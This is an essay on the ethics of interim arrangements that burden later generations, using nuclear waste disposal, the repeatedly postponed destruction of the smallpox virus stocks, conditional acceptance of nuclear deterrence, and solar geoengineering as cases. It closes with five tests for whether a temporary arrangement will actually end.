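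Suppose, for example, that burying the waste costs 10 and storing it for one generation costs 1. A generation that considers only its own budget saves 9 by storing it, and so does every generation after that. After ten generations, they have spent as much on storage as burial would have cost, and the waste still isn't buried. Hansson compares the problem to people walking across a lawn, where one crossing does no harm but enough of them kill the grass. Another year of research always looks reasonable, and he thinks nobody in the debate wants to point out how long the total delay could become. The owners of unsafe storage sites don't want attention, and opponents of nuclear power don't want to weaken their argument that there is no acceptable way to dispose of the waste.

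Waiting can still be right. A generation that cared about all its successors would wait as long as it expected the improvement in burial to outweigh the drawbacks of delay, including the risk of an accident during storage. It could not justify the delay by giving less weight to distant harm. Hansson calculates that at a discount rate of only 0.5% a year, one death today would count for more than ten billion deaths 4,620 years from now. The committee also saw no ethical basis for discounting future damage to health.

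The case against storage depends heavily on how long the storage is meant to last. A surface store and its packaging can serve for 100 to 300 years, so storing waste this way for 100,000 years would mean rebuilding everything about 330 to 1,000 times. If each rebuilding had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that all would succeed is 97% for three rebuildings but under 4% for 330. The 99% figure is invented, and later people could repair some failures, but the calculation shows why it is consistent to reject permanent storage and accept storage for a century or two. The committee itself called supervised storage a very safe interim procedure, and it expected the construction of repositories to take decades, with pauses for review.

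### What is an undue burden?

The committee reprinted the International Atomic Energy Agency's principles for managing radioactive waste. One is that the waste must not impose "undue burdens on future generations". Another is that its predicted effects on their health must be no greater than people would accept today. The Carnegie Council notes that countries with nuclear power have taken the first principle to mean that they should bury the waste deep underground.

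The principle does not mention burial, though, and burial has burdens of its own. Somebody should keep records of the site, and if it leaks, later generations will have to deal with it. Whether burial satisfies the principle depends on what counts as an "undue" burden.

The opposing principle, that later people should be free to choose, also needed the same qualification. Under an early draft of the 1995 opinion, what one generation leaves to the next was acceptable only if it did not restrict the later generation's freedom in any major use of the Earth's resources. Kotra (1995), in *Review and Comment on Report on RWMC Collective Opinion*, assessed the draft for the American nuclear regulator and objected that no use of a scarce resource could pass that test. She added that making long-lived waste was arguably irrevocable in itself and would limit the freedom of hundreds of generations.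 The published version requires only that people today do not "unduly restrict" later people's freedom. Because both principles have the same qualification, neither can settle which of them matters more.

### The case for keeping the waste within reach

The American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette made the best-known argument against burial in her 1993 book *Burying Uncertainty*. She argued that nobody can verify predictions of how rock, water and people will behave over thousands of years, and that sealing a repository hides this uncertainty without reducing it. Tondel and Lindahl draw on her work to make the practical case for retrievability, the ability to take the waste out again. People who can reach the containers can monitor them, repair leaks and move the waste if someone invents a safer method. A leak from a sealed repository might contaminate groundwater while nobody could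 reach the source.

Some opponents of burial would keep the waste accessible for as long as it is dangerous. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, calls this rolling stewardship, in which each generation would inspect and repackage the waste and teach the next one how to do it. Joint Project (2025) similarly rejects what it calls "burying and forgetting".

In *Nuclear Waste and Nuclear Ethics*, a study for a Dutch government commission, Damveld and van den Berg (2000) reached much the same conclusion. They judged permanent storage above ground to be ethically the least bad choice, partly because salt and clay, the underground options in the Netherlands, are poorly suited to permanent access. They also describe a German proposal to entrust the waste to institutions modelled on monasteries and universities, which have lasted unusually long. But Europe's oldest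 universities have existed for only about 900 years, less than 1% of the time required.

Damveld and van den Berg saw the contradiction in their own position. They distrust burial partly because people make mistakes, yet permanent storage relies on people forever, and on the store never being bombed. Hansson cites the Russian attacks on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine as a reason not to assume that a store will never be bombed.

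Shrader-Frechette's point about uncertainty therefore applies to both sides. Geologists are unsure how a repository will behave in 50,000 years, but historians would be at least as unsure what kind of government will own a store in 300. The bedrock under Finland is well over a billion years old, while no state has lasted even 100,000 years. Her argument is much stronger as a case against sealing a repository too early, because doubts about its safety cost far less to investigate before burial than afterwards. In 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government not to approve the planned repository without better evidence that the copper canisters would resist corrosion. The government approved it four years later.

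Both camps want to treat later generations fairly but disagree about what that requires. In *Intergenerational justice starts now*, Schwarz (2022) observes that reversible disposal gives later generations control over the waste, while sealing it in frees them from having to act. In *High-Level Radioactive Waste and Intergenerational Equity*, Teramoto (2023) describes a similar trade-off between sharing the burdens and sharing the power to decide.

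### Which later generations?

In *Specifying the Concept of Future Generations*, Kermisch (2015) distinguishes close generations, who still remember the waste and where it is, from remote generations, who have forgotten. She compares surface storage, a sealed repository, and a repository whose shafts are still open so that people can retrieve the waste.

| Criterion | Surface storage | Open repository | Sealed repository | Does it matter after people forget? |
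|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between waste and people | Worst | Joint best | Joint best | Yes |
| Safety barriers | Worst | Middle | Best | Yes |
| Chance that people come into contact with the waste | Worst | Middle | Best | Yes |
| Monitoring and repair | Best | Middle | Worst | No |
| Security against theft and attack | Worst | Middle | Best | No |
| Freedom to choose another method | Best | Middle | Worst | No |

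Close generations face a real trade-off, since surface storage gives them the most freedom and a sealed repository the most safety. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that thieves could remove waste from an open repository in a few days but would need several years to remove it from a sealed one. Remote generations face no trade-off, because people who don't know that the waste exists can't monitor it or choose a better method. For them, access has no advantages left, and the sealed repository is the best of the three options on every criterion that still applies. Kermisch concludes that retrievability has fewer benefits than its supporters usually assume.

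Her ranking doesn't specify how much each criterion matters, so a close generation can't use it alone to choose. It also depends on when people forget about the waste. Kermisch adopts the French nuclear regulator's view that this is unlikely to happen within 500 years. *A Future Design Approach to Nuclear Waste Repository Siting* (2026) counts about 5,000 generations in 100,000 years, and at that rate the close ones might be only the first 25. But the waste is most dangerous in its first few centuries, so the close generations matter out of proportion to their number.

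People could forget a waste site sooner. Poor record-keeping and lost knowledge at Maxey Flats, a low-level waste site in the United States, led to a very expensive clean-up within decades, according to the head of the Nuclear Energy Agency in a talk reported by JAIF, a Japanese industry body. People can also disregard a warning they remember. Hundreds of stones along the Japanese coast commemorate past tsunamis, and some carry warnings not to build any lower down. Tondel and Lindahl report that people ignored most of the stones.

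An open repository that people abandon is worse than a sealed one, because water and intruders can get in through the shafts. Kermisch argued in a talk, *Nuclear waste, retrievability and future generations* (2023), that keeping closure reversible may do some good while institutions control the site but could be very harmful afterwards. If a society keeps a repository open for the benefits of access, somebody has to give up those benefits and close the shafts while people still know how.

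### Is burial reversible?

Supporters of staged burial say that it keeps choices open too. The philosopher Jan Peter Bergen (2015) tests that claim in *Reversible Experiments*. He treats nuclear energy as an experiment on society, which the experimenters should be able to stop if it goes badly. He concludes that a government could not switch from burial to another method if problems arose, and that burial does not do as much as possible to undo the harm.

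Bergen's evidence on the first question comes from the United States. In 1957 a committee of the National Research Council recommended burying the waste in rock, with no concern for retrieving it. The government proposed a first site at Lyons, Kansas, in 1970 but dropped it two years later, partly because old oil and gas boreholes had punctured the ground. Officials considered other methods, including disposal under the seabed and in space, but critics, rising stocks of spent fuel and the end of reprocessing pushed them towards burial in rock, the method they knew best. Bergen calls this lock-in, even though the country had hardly built anything, because laws, research budgets and habits of thought favoured burial.

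Bergen admits that lock-in is hard to prove when nobody has a better alternative, since people who stick with the best available method for 70 years may simply be right. His second argument doesn't have this weakness. He ranks ways of undoing harm from best to worst, starting with two that remove the source, followed by containing it and then compensating the victims. Burial only contains the waste. A technique called partitioning and transmutation, which separates the longest-lived elements and converts them into shorter-lived ones, might one day cut the dangerous period to between 500 and 1,000 years, but by the time it is ready, much of the waste may be set in glass behind sealed tunnels. Bergen also repeats the sociologist Yannick Barthe's objection that retrieval gets harder with every decade, while new techniques and signs of a leak, which could give people a reason to retrieve the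 waste, become more likely.

Hansson doubts that anyone could make the waste permanently irretrievable. Two centuries ago, nobody could recover a heavy object from 500 metres down in the sea, but an underwater robot might do it today. Tunnelling robots may one day recover waste from sealed repositories. Irreversibility is a matter of degree here too, since sealing a repository makes the decision harder to reverse, but later technology may reduce that difficulty.

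### Making control unnecessary but possible

The 1995 opinion proposed a compromise like this, in which a country fills its repository in stages, watches how it behaves, and takes the waste out if something is wrong. Sealing the repository requires a separate decision, which people can postpone for a while. Once sealed, the site should be safe without guards, even if everyone forgets about it. Anyone who remembers it can still dig up the waste, at some expense, much as miners extract toxic ores.

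In a 2023 talk, Kermisch lists containers, backfill, layout and closure as separate features with separate effects, and argues that it makes no sense to judge retrievability as a whole. For example, longer-lasting containers would be easier to lift out and would also hold the waste better if nobody retrieved them. An open shaft makes retrieval easier but weakens the barriers. A designer who wants to leave later generations a choice without leaving them work should prefer features like longer-lasting containers, which do no harm if everybody forgets about them.

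A repository's weak point is that people might dig into it by accident. Kotra thought it reasonable to assume that a society able to break into one could also recognise the danger and deal with it. But German drillers had gone deeper than a kilometre by the 1870s, about two decades before anyone discovered radioactivity, which suggests that a society could reach the waste without recognising the danger. The Nuclear Energy Agency's committee relied instead on choosing sites where people would have little reason to drill, and judged the remaining risk very small.

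Access to the waste alone doesn't give later generations much of a choice either. As Kermisch points out, they would also need trained workers and another method to switch to, so someone has to keep doing research. If a country keeps its repository open for a century but closes its laboratories, later generations will pay for an option they have little chance of using.

### Power over people who cannot answer

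Sugawara (2025) uses the idea of domination to analyze projects that span generations. In the political philosophy of Philip Pettit and others, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in their life without being answerable to them. The power need not be used, so even a kind master dominates a slave. The idea is useful here because it distinguishes how much harm people suffer and how much say they have.

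The living have this kind of power over later generations whatever they do with the waste. Burying it leaves later people with a decision they could not contest, while storing it forces them to guard it or face the consequences. Nobody can remove this inequality, because later people cannot hold the dead to account, but the living can reduce it by leaving records, money and a chance to reverse what they did.

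However, giving control of the waste to what Kermisch distinguishes as close generations reduces our power over them but increases their power over remote generations. A society that keeps a repository open may neglect it, raid it for plutonium or run out of money before closing it, and people 5,000 years later would suffer the results. Leaving a choice to "future generations" means leaving it to the next few, who will decide for all the others.

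### Four countries

Finland has come closest to burying its nuclear waste permanently. In 1983 its government set a timetable for the power companies to choose a site by 2000 and start burying fuel around 2020. Parliament approved the site, next to the Olkiluoto power station, in 2001, and construction began in 2016. The company in charge, Posiva, applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021, but the safety review took much longer than planned. Finland had an easier option at first, exporting much of its waste to the Soviet Union and then Russia well into the 1990s, according to Hansson.

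Sweden uses the same method. Its waste company, SKB, applied in 2011 to build a repository at Forsmark and hoped to open it around 2025. The government approved it in 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

French law has required reversibility since 2006. The planned repository, Cigéo, near the village of Bure, must allow people to change course for at least 100 years. The same law set 2025 as the target for opening it, but the waste agency, Andra, did not apply for permission to build until January 2023.

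| | Original target for the first waste | Latest position | Planned closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | About 2020 | Built and tested, but still without an operating licence at the end of 2025 | About 2120 |
| Sweden | About 2025 | Under construction, with the first waste expected in the late 2030s | About 2090 |
| France | 2025 | Application under review, with no waste expected before the later 2030s | After at least a century of reversible operation |
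| United States | 1998 | No repository for fuel from power stations | None set |

The United States has yet to open a permanent disposal site for spent fuel from power stations. A 1982 law required the federal government to start taking the fuel in 1998. In 1987 Congress narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which the state fought from the beginning, and the Obama administration gave up on the site in 2010. When *Deep Time* described the deadlock in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reactors were still producing about 2,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The country does bury some military waste in New Mexico, but power companies still keep their fuel where they used it. They have sued the government for failing to take it, and taxpayers have paid them more than $10 billion.

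The Department of Energy may not build its own interim stores, because Congress feared that they would take the place of a repository. A plan for retrievable surface stores had failed in 1975, partly because of the same fear. The fuel went into interim storage anyway, at dozens of power stations that nobody had chosen for the purpose.

Easier politics helped the Nordic countries make progress, whatever part ethics played. Both chose sites in municipalities that already had a nuclear power station and agreed to host the waste. They also made the companies that produced the waste responsible for disposing of it. This did not guarantee that disposal would happen on schedule, but it meant that a company still in business had a duty to finish the work.

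### An open option has a keeper

The argument for keeping options open is usually based on what a choice is worth to the people who will make it. The earlier model subtracted a yearly cost for guarding an open option but did not specify who would pay it. With nuclear waste, the people who pay to keep the option open and the people who benefit from it may live centuries apart. For example, someone who replaces a cask in 2300 may gain nothing except the ability to leave the job to a later generation.

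The people who inherit the waste will not have agreed to look after it, and many of today's keepers haven't either. American towns that accepted a power station for a few decades now have casks of waste beside a closed reactor. Asking the neighbours helps, but in Nagra's *Ethics should be tangible*, an ethicist who advises the Swiss government on its repository says it isn't enough to ask everyone here whether they agree, because the project also affects future generations. *A Future Design Approach to Nuclear Waste Repository Siting* finds that Finland, Sweden and France have considered the matter almost entirely from the point of view of people alive now.

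Future generations can't consent to the waste they inherit, so it matters more whether they will be able to refuse the work of looking after it. They can stop watching a sealed repository, and if the engineers were right, no harm will follow. But if the waste is still in casks, they have to either keep watching it or build a repository themselves.

The same difference applies to other options that people might want to leave open. The minerals under Antarctica will still be there if every government forgets about them, so postponing a decision on mining places almost no burden on later people. The last stocks of smallpox virus survive only in freezers that somebody has to power and guard, and a guard's mistake could kill people who never had any use for the virus. Other interim arrangements fall between these two, and how much they burden later people depends on what would happen if everyone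 stopped looking after them.

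## How do temporary arrangements become permanent?

Spent fuel stored temporarily at American power stations has stayed there for decades, though nobody ever decided that it should. Governments have repeatedly postponed destroying the last official stocks of smallpox virus. The Catholic Church temporarily accepted nuclear deterrence, on a condition that it later judged the nuclear powers had not met. Nobody has yet tried to cool the whole planet by reflecting sunlight, but if people did, they could come to depend on it so heavily that stopping would be dangerous.

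### The last stocks of smallpox virus

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). The last known natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. In 1980 the World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) vote, declared the disease eradicated. By the mid-1980s two government laboratories, one in the United States and one in what is now Russia, held all known stocks of the virus. In 1986 a WHO committee recommended destroying these stocks.

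| Year | Decision | What was due next |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Experts recommend destruction | Destruction by the end of 1993 |
| 1994 | Experts propose a new date, but WHO's board postpones the matter | Destruction by June 1995 |
| 1996 | The Assembly recommends destruction, subject to another vote | Destruction by June 1999 |
| 1999 | The Assembly allows "temporary retention" | An end to retention by 2002 |
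| 2002 | The Assembly extends temporary retention for research | No date |
| 2007 | The Assembly reaffirms that the virus should go, but postpones | A discussion in 2011 |
| 2011 | The Assembly reaffirms this again, but postpones | A discussion in 2014 |
| 2014 | The Assembly sets no date | Further discussion |
| 2016 | The Assembly asks experts what research still needs the virus | A discussion in 2019 |
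| 2019 | The Assembly sets no date | Further discussion |
| 2024 | The Assembly endorses continued retention | A review by 2029 |

WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) explains the early delays. The 1993 date for destroying the virus passed because scientists raised concerns about research and public health. According to the United Nations' *Destruction of Smallpox Virus by 1999 Recommended by Executive Board* (1996), WHO's board recommended in January 1996 that the virus be destroyed by 30 June 1999. The Assembly agreed, but wanted to use the three years to build a broader consensus. When WHO surveyed its 191 members in 1998, there was near-consensus among the 79 that replied, with 74 favouring destruction and only one opposing it. WHO's expert committee was more divided in January 1999, when five of its nine members wanted to destroy the virus that year, two wanted a review in five years,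 and two wanted to keep it.

The 1999 decision allowed the laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, but WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003) reports that the Assembly then authorised a further temporary retention. By then governments were worried about bioterrorism, and VOA reported that they set no new deadline. The next delay was for four years, according to CIDRAP's *WHO postpones smallpox virus destruction by 4 years* (2007). In 2011 the United States and Russia wanted to wait five years before discussing a date, while many other countries wanted to destroy the virus as soon as possible. After two days of argument they settled on three years, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO puts back decision on smallpox virus samples* (2011).

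The purpose of the deadlines changed over time. Until 1999, they were dates for destroying the virus. The 2002 deadline was to stop keeping it, and every deadline since then has been to discuss the issue again. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* reports that the Assembly most recently endorsed keeping the virus in 2024 and plans a review in 2029, or sooner if necessary. The agenda for the May 2026 Assembly, published by the campaign group People's Health Movement (2026), had no separate item on smallpox.

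### Reasons to keep the virus, and reasons to destroy it

The two experts who wanted to keep the virus in 1999 made a pure option-value argument, that nobody should rule out discoveries it might make possible. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, gives a more specific reason. The virus alters the human immune response in ways that scientists are only starting to understand, and studying these effects may require the intact virus.

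The main reason to destroy the remaining smallpox virus is that it could escape, and few people now have any immunity. The last person to die of smallpox, a medical photographer, Janet Parker, fell ill in 1978 while working in a Birmingham building that housed a smallpox laboratory. WHO's inspectors have found that the two laboratories that still hold the virus meet international standards, but People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* points out that the inspectors keep suggesting improvements. Supporters of destruction also think the virus has taught scientists most of what they need. Asher cites a 2010 review for WHO that found the stocks served no essential public health purpose.

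In 2014, staff at an American government laboratory found six forgotten vials of live virus from the 1950s. People who want to keep the official stocks see the discovery as evidence that other vials may exist and that the world needs drugs and vaccines against the virus. The discovery also shows how badly people can look after a virus they mean to keep.

Both sides also point out that someone might be able to recreate the virus from published information. Weinstein takes this as a reason to keep the stocks. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* accepts that it may make destruction pointless in a technical sense, but still argues for destroying the stocks because other states could use them to justify their own weapons programmes. The article adds that any outbreak after that would have to be deliberate, but a forgotten vial could also cause one by accident. If scientists could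 recreate the virus, destroying the stocks would be less final than it once was, which weakens both the case for keeping them and the case for destroying them.

Keeping the virus has brought benefits. In 2018 American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug against smallpox, and WHO reports that member states credited research on the virus with helping in emergencies caused by mpox, a related disease. So the delay may have been right. But nobody ever said how much research would be enough. In 2011 the Assembly said it would set a date for destroying the virus when "research outcomes crucial to an improved public health response" allowed. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), most of its experts thought in 2018 that new vaccines no longer required the live virus, apart from studies already under way. They still wanted it for developing drugs, particularly a second one that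 worked differently from tecovirimat. American regulators approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. In 2024 the experts recommended developing more drugs, partly because resistance to tecovirimat had appeared in a few mpox patients.

Each of these requests was sensible, but as with nuclear waste, sensible delays can add up to a mistake. Suppose a new drug is worth 3 units and each extension adds 1 unit of risk and expense. If people expect the drug within the next few years, the extension looks worthwhile. But if the drug is repeatedly delayed, they can use the same benefit of 3 to justify five extensions in a row, accepting a total of 5 in risk and expense. To avoid this, they would have to compare the benefit with all the risk and expense they have already accepted, and check whether earlier forecasts came true.

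Chance can't easily explain the pattern either. The virus could have been destroyed on about ten occasions since 1993, and if each decision had been a coin toss, the probability of it surviving all ten would have been about 1 in 1,000. One cause is that a delay can be reversed later but destruction can't, so another delay looks like the cautious choice at every meeting. Another is that the two governments with the virus have wanted to keep it, and the Assembly can't force them to give it up.

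### Nuclear deterrence on condition

Deterrence prevents attack by threatening to retaliate. This raised a moral problem for Catholic thinkers because the Church condemns the deliberate killing of civilians, which nuclear deterrence seemed to threaten. In a June 1982 message to the United Nations, Pope John Paul II wrote that deterrence based on balance could still be morally acceptable under the conditions of the time, though only as "a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament" and not as an end in itself.

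In 1983 the American bishops' pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance. Deterrence could serve only to stop others from using nuclear weapons, so plans to fight and win a nuclear war were unacceptable. A country should have enough weapons to deter but not seek superiority. The bishops also wanted governments to judge every proposed new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely.

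The Holy See, the Church's central government, gradually concluded that the condition had failed. In 2005 its representative at the UN, Archbishop Celestino Migliore, said that it had never accepted deterrence as a permanent measure, and that deterrence was now preventing disarmament by driving the development of new weapons. In a paper presented in Vienna in 2014, the Holy See questioned whether possessing nuclear weapons was still morally different from using them. It joined the new Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in September 2017. Two months later Pope Francis, also taking into account the risk of accidents, condemned the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession". He repeated the judgement in 2019, calling possession immoral in a passage quoted in *Pope Leo and Nuclear War* (2026).

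His successor has kept to this position. Leo XIV (2025), in *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, wrote that deterrence rests on fear and domination by force in relations between countries. Abouna's *The Magisterium of the Popes and nuclear weapons* records his comments on the eve of the February 2026 expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. On 1 May the Holy See Mission (2026) told a UN conference that governments were expanding and modernising their arsenals and should commit to disarmament "rather than perpetuating deterrence". A few days later Leo told reporters that the Church had spoken out against all nuclear weapons for years, according to The Tablet's *Church against ‘all nuclear weapons’ says Leo after latest Trump claims* (2026).

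The condition may not have failed as clearly as these statements suggest. The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and is now about 12,000. If the bishops had asked governments to halve the 1986 total every 15 years, governments would have met the target in 2001 and 2016 and fallen slightly behind by 2026. But most of the reductions followed the end of the Cold War, and they have slowed greatly since. No nuclear power has a plan to reach zero. The Holy See's case is therefore stronger if "a step towards disarmament" means a policy that aims at zero than if it means a smaller arsenal. Neither the pope nor the bishops gave a date or a number that would have settled the question.

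### Does deterrence keep the peace?

Many strategists reject the idea that deterrence was only a stopgap. They point out that the great powers fought two world wars in the 30 years before 1945 and have not fought a third. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make governments cautious, because even a reckless leader can see what a nuclear war would do to his own country. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped create the theory of deterrence, doubted in 2009 that a world without nuclear weapons would be safer. Countries would still know how to build them, and in a crisis each would have a reason to rebuild first.

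The long peace is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Two hostile powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949. Even if the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for those 77 years would have been 46%. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war in the next century would be 63%.

Defenders of nuclear deterrence can reply that the alternative is dangerous too. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight a war every 50 years on average, and that each war would kill 70 million people, roughly as many as the Second World War. That would average 1.4 million deaths a year. If a nuclear war would kill two billion, deterrence saves lives on average only if the yearly risk of nuclear war is below 0.07%, or about one in 1,400, and nobody knows whether it is. Anyone who thinks a nuclear war might permanently end civilisation will want the risk to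 be lower still.

Schelling's argument is a better reason to disarm slowly than to stop trying. It also shows how hard it is to meet the Church's condition for accepting deterrence, which was that it lead to disarmament. NATO has declared that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. That policy may be prudent for any one alliance, but if every nuclear power adopts it, none can disarm first and the weapons will always exist. Deterrence gave each government a reason to wait for the others.

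Withdrawing approval from an interim arrangement doesn't give a government a way out of it. Critics of the Holy See can fairly ask what a government should do once it accepts that possession is immoral. If it disarms alone, it may expose its people to attack. If it keeps its weapons while it negotiates, it returns to something like the position of 1982.

### Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

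Solar geoengineering would reflect a little sunlight back into space, most likely by spreading fine particles in the stratosphere. The direct costs would be low, but the particles could change rainfall and would not remove carbon dioxide.

Supporters of cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere usually present it as a temporary measure while countries cut their emissions. But the particles fall out within a year or two, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If people stopped renewing the particles, the warming they had masked would soon appear, which climate scientists call termination shock.

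Suppose emissions would warm the planet by 0.2°C a decade and geoengineering offset all of that warming for 50 years, a total of 1°C. If geoengineering stopped suddenly, most of that warming could arrive within a decade or two, up to five times as fast as it would have otherwise. Plants, animals and farmers would have much less time to adapt. The longer people used geoengineering while emissions continued, the more dangerous stopping would become.

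To stop geoengineering safely, people would have to reduce the cooling very slowly or remove the carbon dioxide first. In 2016 Simone Tilmes and two colleagues modelled a world that starts to cut emissions only once it has warmed by 2°C. Without geoengineering, the temperature peaked at 3°C and stayed above 2°C for 160 years, so holding it at 2°C would have required geoengineering for all of that time. In 2023 Susanne Baur and colleagues looked at many possible emissions pathways and found that geoengineering could last for centuries, depending on how fast countries cut emissions, how much carbon they later removed and how strongly the climate responded.

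Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that people exaggerate the danger of termination shock. A brief interruption would do little harm, because the particles take time to fall. They thought the system could survive all but the most extreme catastrophes if a few powerful countries ran it together and kept spare equipment. This is plausible over a few decades, but over 160 years even a 0.1% yearly chance of a long interruption adds up to about 15%. Seth Baum and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that a war or pandemic bad enough to ground the aircraft would leave the survivors to cope with rapid warming as well.

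### Passing the technology to the next generation

Nobody can yet deploy solar geoengineering on a large scale, so people today can still decide whether their successors should have it. Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks*, treat this as a game between two generations:

1. The present generation decides whether to pay for research, and how much to cut emissions.
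2. Everyone learns whether the climate is mildly or strongly sensitive to carbon.
3. The next generation decides how much geoengineering to use, if it has inherited the technology.

The next generation may be biased towards using it. It might panic in an emergency, feel that it ought to use something so expensive, or give in to the scientists and companies who built it. It might also simply get used to the idea. Let A be the share of the extra carbon that the present generation avoids emitting, and D the share whose warming the next generation hides. The next generation chooses D to minimise

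λ²(1 − A − D)² + (1 − β)ρD,

where λ is the sensitivity of the climate, ρ is the harm from side effects and β is the bias. The first term is the damage from the remaining warming. The second is the harm from side effects as the next generation sees it. With β = 0 it counts them in full, and with β = 1 it ignores them. Its best choice is

D = 1 − A − (1 − β)ρ/(2λ²),

or no geoengineering at all if that number is negative. Cutting emissions further therefore makes geoengineering less tempting. The present generation works backwards from this formula, but counts the side effects in full.

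In an example with invented numbers, avoiding all the extra carbon would cost 100, and the cost rises with the square of the cut. The climate has a one-in-five chance of being sensitive, in which case λ is 2. Otherwise it is mild and λ is 1. Hiding all the warming would cause side effects worth 120. If the technology didn't exist, the present generation would do best to avoid 62% of the carbon.

| Bias of the next generation | Carbon avoided now | Share hidden in a mild climate | Share hidden in a sensitive climate | Most that research is worth |
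|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0% | 34% | 6.4 |
| 25% | 55% | 0% | 34% | 6.0 |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 33% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% | Nothing, since even free research adds 22 to total costs |

Without bias, the technology works as insurance, and the next generation uses it only if the climate turns out to be sensitive. The present generation cuts emissions less than it otherwise would. Goeschl and colleagues regard this as a reasonable response to having a second way to limit the damage, though many people fear it. At a bias of 25%, the present generation cuts just enough extra carbon to keep the next generation from using the technology in a mild climate. At 50%, research is barely worth doing, and at 100% a ban on research is the better choice. With other numbers, the present generation may even cut emissions more than it would if the technology had never existed.

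These results depend on the present generation caring about its successors and correctly judging the side effects of geoengineering. A selfish generation could use the promise of geoengineering as an excuse to cut emissions less. If later generations worried less about the side effects because they had learned that these were mild, their apparent bias would reflect better knowledge, and banning the research would be a mistake.

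The model also ends with the next generation, so nobody in it ever has to stop. If a third generation inherited a planet with 1°C of warming already masked, it might carry on even if it had no bias and disliked the side effects, because stopping would do more harm than continuing. The present generation would then have reason to worry about dependence even if it trusted everyone's judgement.

### Should countries agree never to use it?

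In *Solar geoengineering*, Biermann, Oomen and colleagues argue for an international non-use agreement. Governments would agree not to fund development of the technology, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy it or support it in international institutions. The agreement would not forbid climate research in general. Its supporters think solar geoengineering is "not governable in a globally inclusive and just manner" under the present international system, as quoted in *three pathways to nonuse agreements on solar geoengineering*. If it were used, some country would have to decide how warm the planet should be, and others would have to live with that choice for a century or more.

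African governments have given a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering the most support. Their environment ministers called for a non-use mechanism in 2023 and again in 2025, though *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?* (Hassan, 2025) criticises them for leaving civil society largely out of the discussion. No country proposed a resolution at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025, but African states began separate talks on an agreement, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)* (2025). In May 2026, a UN Environment Programme working paper found that solar geoengineering was not "a viable climate response". *Precaution Means Non-Use*, by the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign, welcomed the finding but complained that the paper's conclusions did not consistently follow from its evidence. More than 600 academics support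 the campaign.

Supporters of research answer that warming is dangerous too, and that a desperate government might one day use the technology whether or not anyone understood it. Some of the possible benefits are large. *Solar Radiation Modification is projected to increase land carbon storage* (Parry, Ritchie and colleagues, 2025) projects that it would help protect the Amazon rainforest as well as store more carbon on land. These projections come from computer models. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (January'2026)* (2026) names two researchers, Dakota Gruener and Daniele Visioni, who favour cautious outdoor experiments. In 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, committed about £57 million to research that includes some small outdoor experiments. The same year a private company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop the technology.

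Stardust's money is a problem for both sides. If public laboratories stop and companies continue, a non-use agreement would mainly stop the careful people, like the leaky ban described earlier. But a company that needs to sell geoengineering is also the kind of lobby that could bias the next generation. An agreement that covered patents and deployment but allowed small public experiments would remove much of the reason to invest, and would give up less knowledge than the full proposal. The scientists who ran those experiments might still become a lobby, though.

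### Tests for an interim arrangement

These cases suggest five questions to ask before accepting an arrangement because it is temporary.

1. Is there an end condition that an outsider could check? "When research permits" and "a step towards disarmament" both left room for endless argument.
2. Does somebody own the ending? A named body should have the duty to end the arrangement once the condition holds, and the power to do so.
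3. Has anyone paid for the exit? People who have to find the money later will be tempted to carry on.
4. Would the arrangement be safe if people neglected it?
5. Does the danger shrink with time? If it grows, each delay makes the next one more likely.

| Test | Smallpox stocks | Nuclear deterrence | Solar geoengineering, if it began now |
|---|---|---|---|
| End condition | Fails, because nobody said which results would be enough | Fails, because disarmament had no date or measure | Fails, though governments could set one |
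| Owner | Partly passes, because WHO inspects the laboratories but cannot make them act | Fails, because each state waits for the others | Fails, because no body has the authority |
| Funded exit | Passes, because destruction is cheap and WHO has had a procedure since 1994 | Partly passes, because states can dismantle warheads but have no agreed way to stay safe without them | Fails, because nobody has set aside money to remove the carbon |
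| Safety if neglected | Fails, as the forgotten vials showed | Fails, because neglected weapons and warning systems can cause accidents | Fails, because neglect causes termination shock |
| Shrinking danger | Mixed, because drugs have improved but immunity has faded | Passed for about two decades after 1986, but not now | Fails until emissions stop and carbon levels fall |

The smallpox stocks do best, mainly because two governments could end the arrangement within weeks. They could also fix its main weakness without destroying anything yet, by listing the research results they need before destruction and agreeing not to add to the list. A strict condition has a drawback, since some of the later research would have been impossible if the laboratories had kept to the 1999 deadline. But the Assembly could still vote openly to keep the virus for good, and governments would then have to defend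 that choice on its merits instead of defending another short delay.

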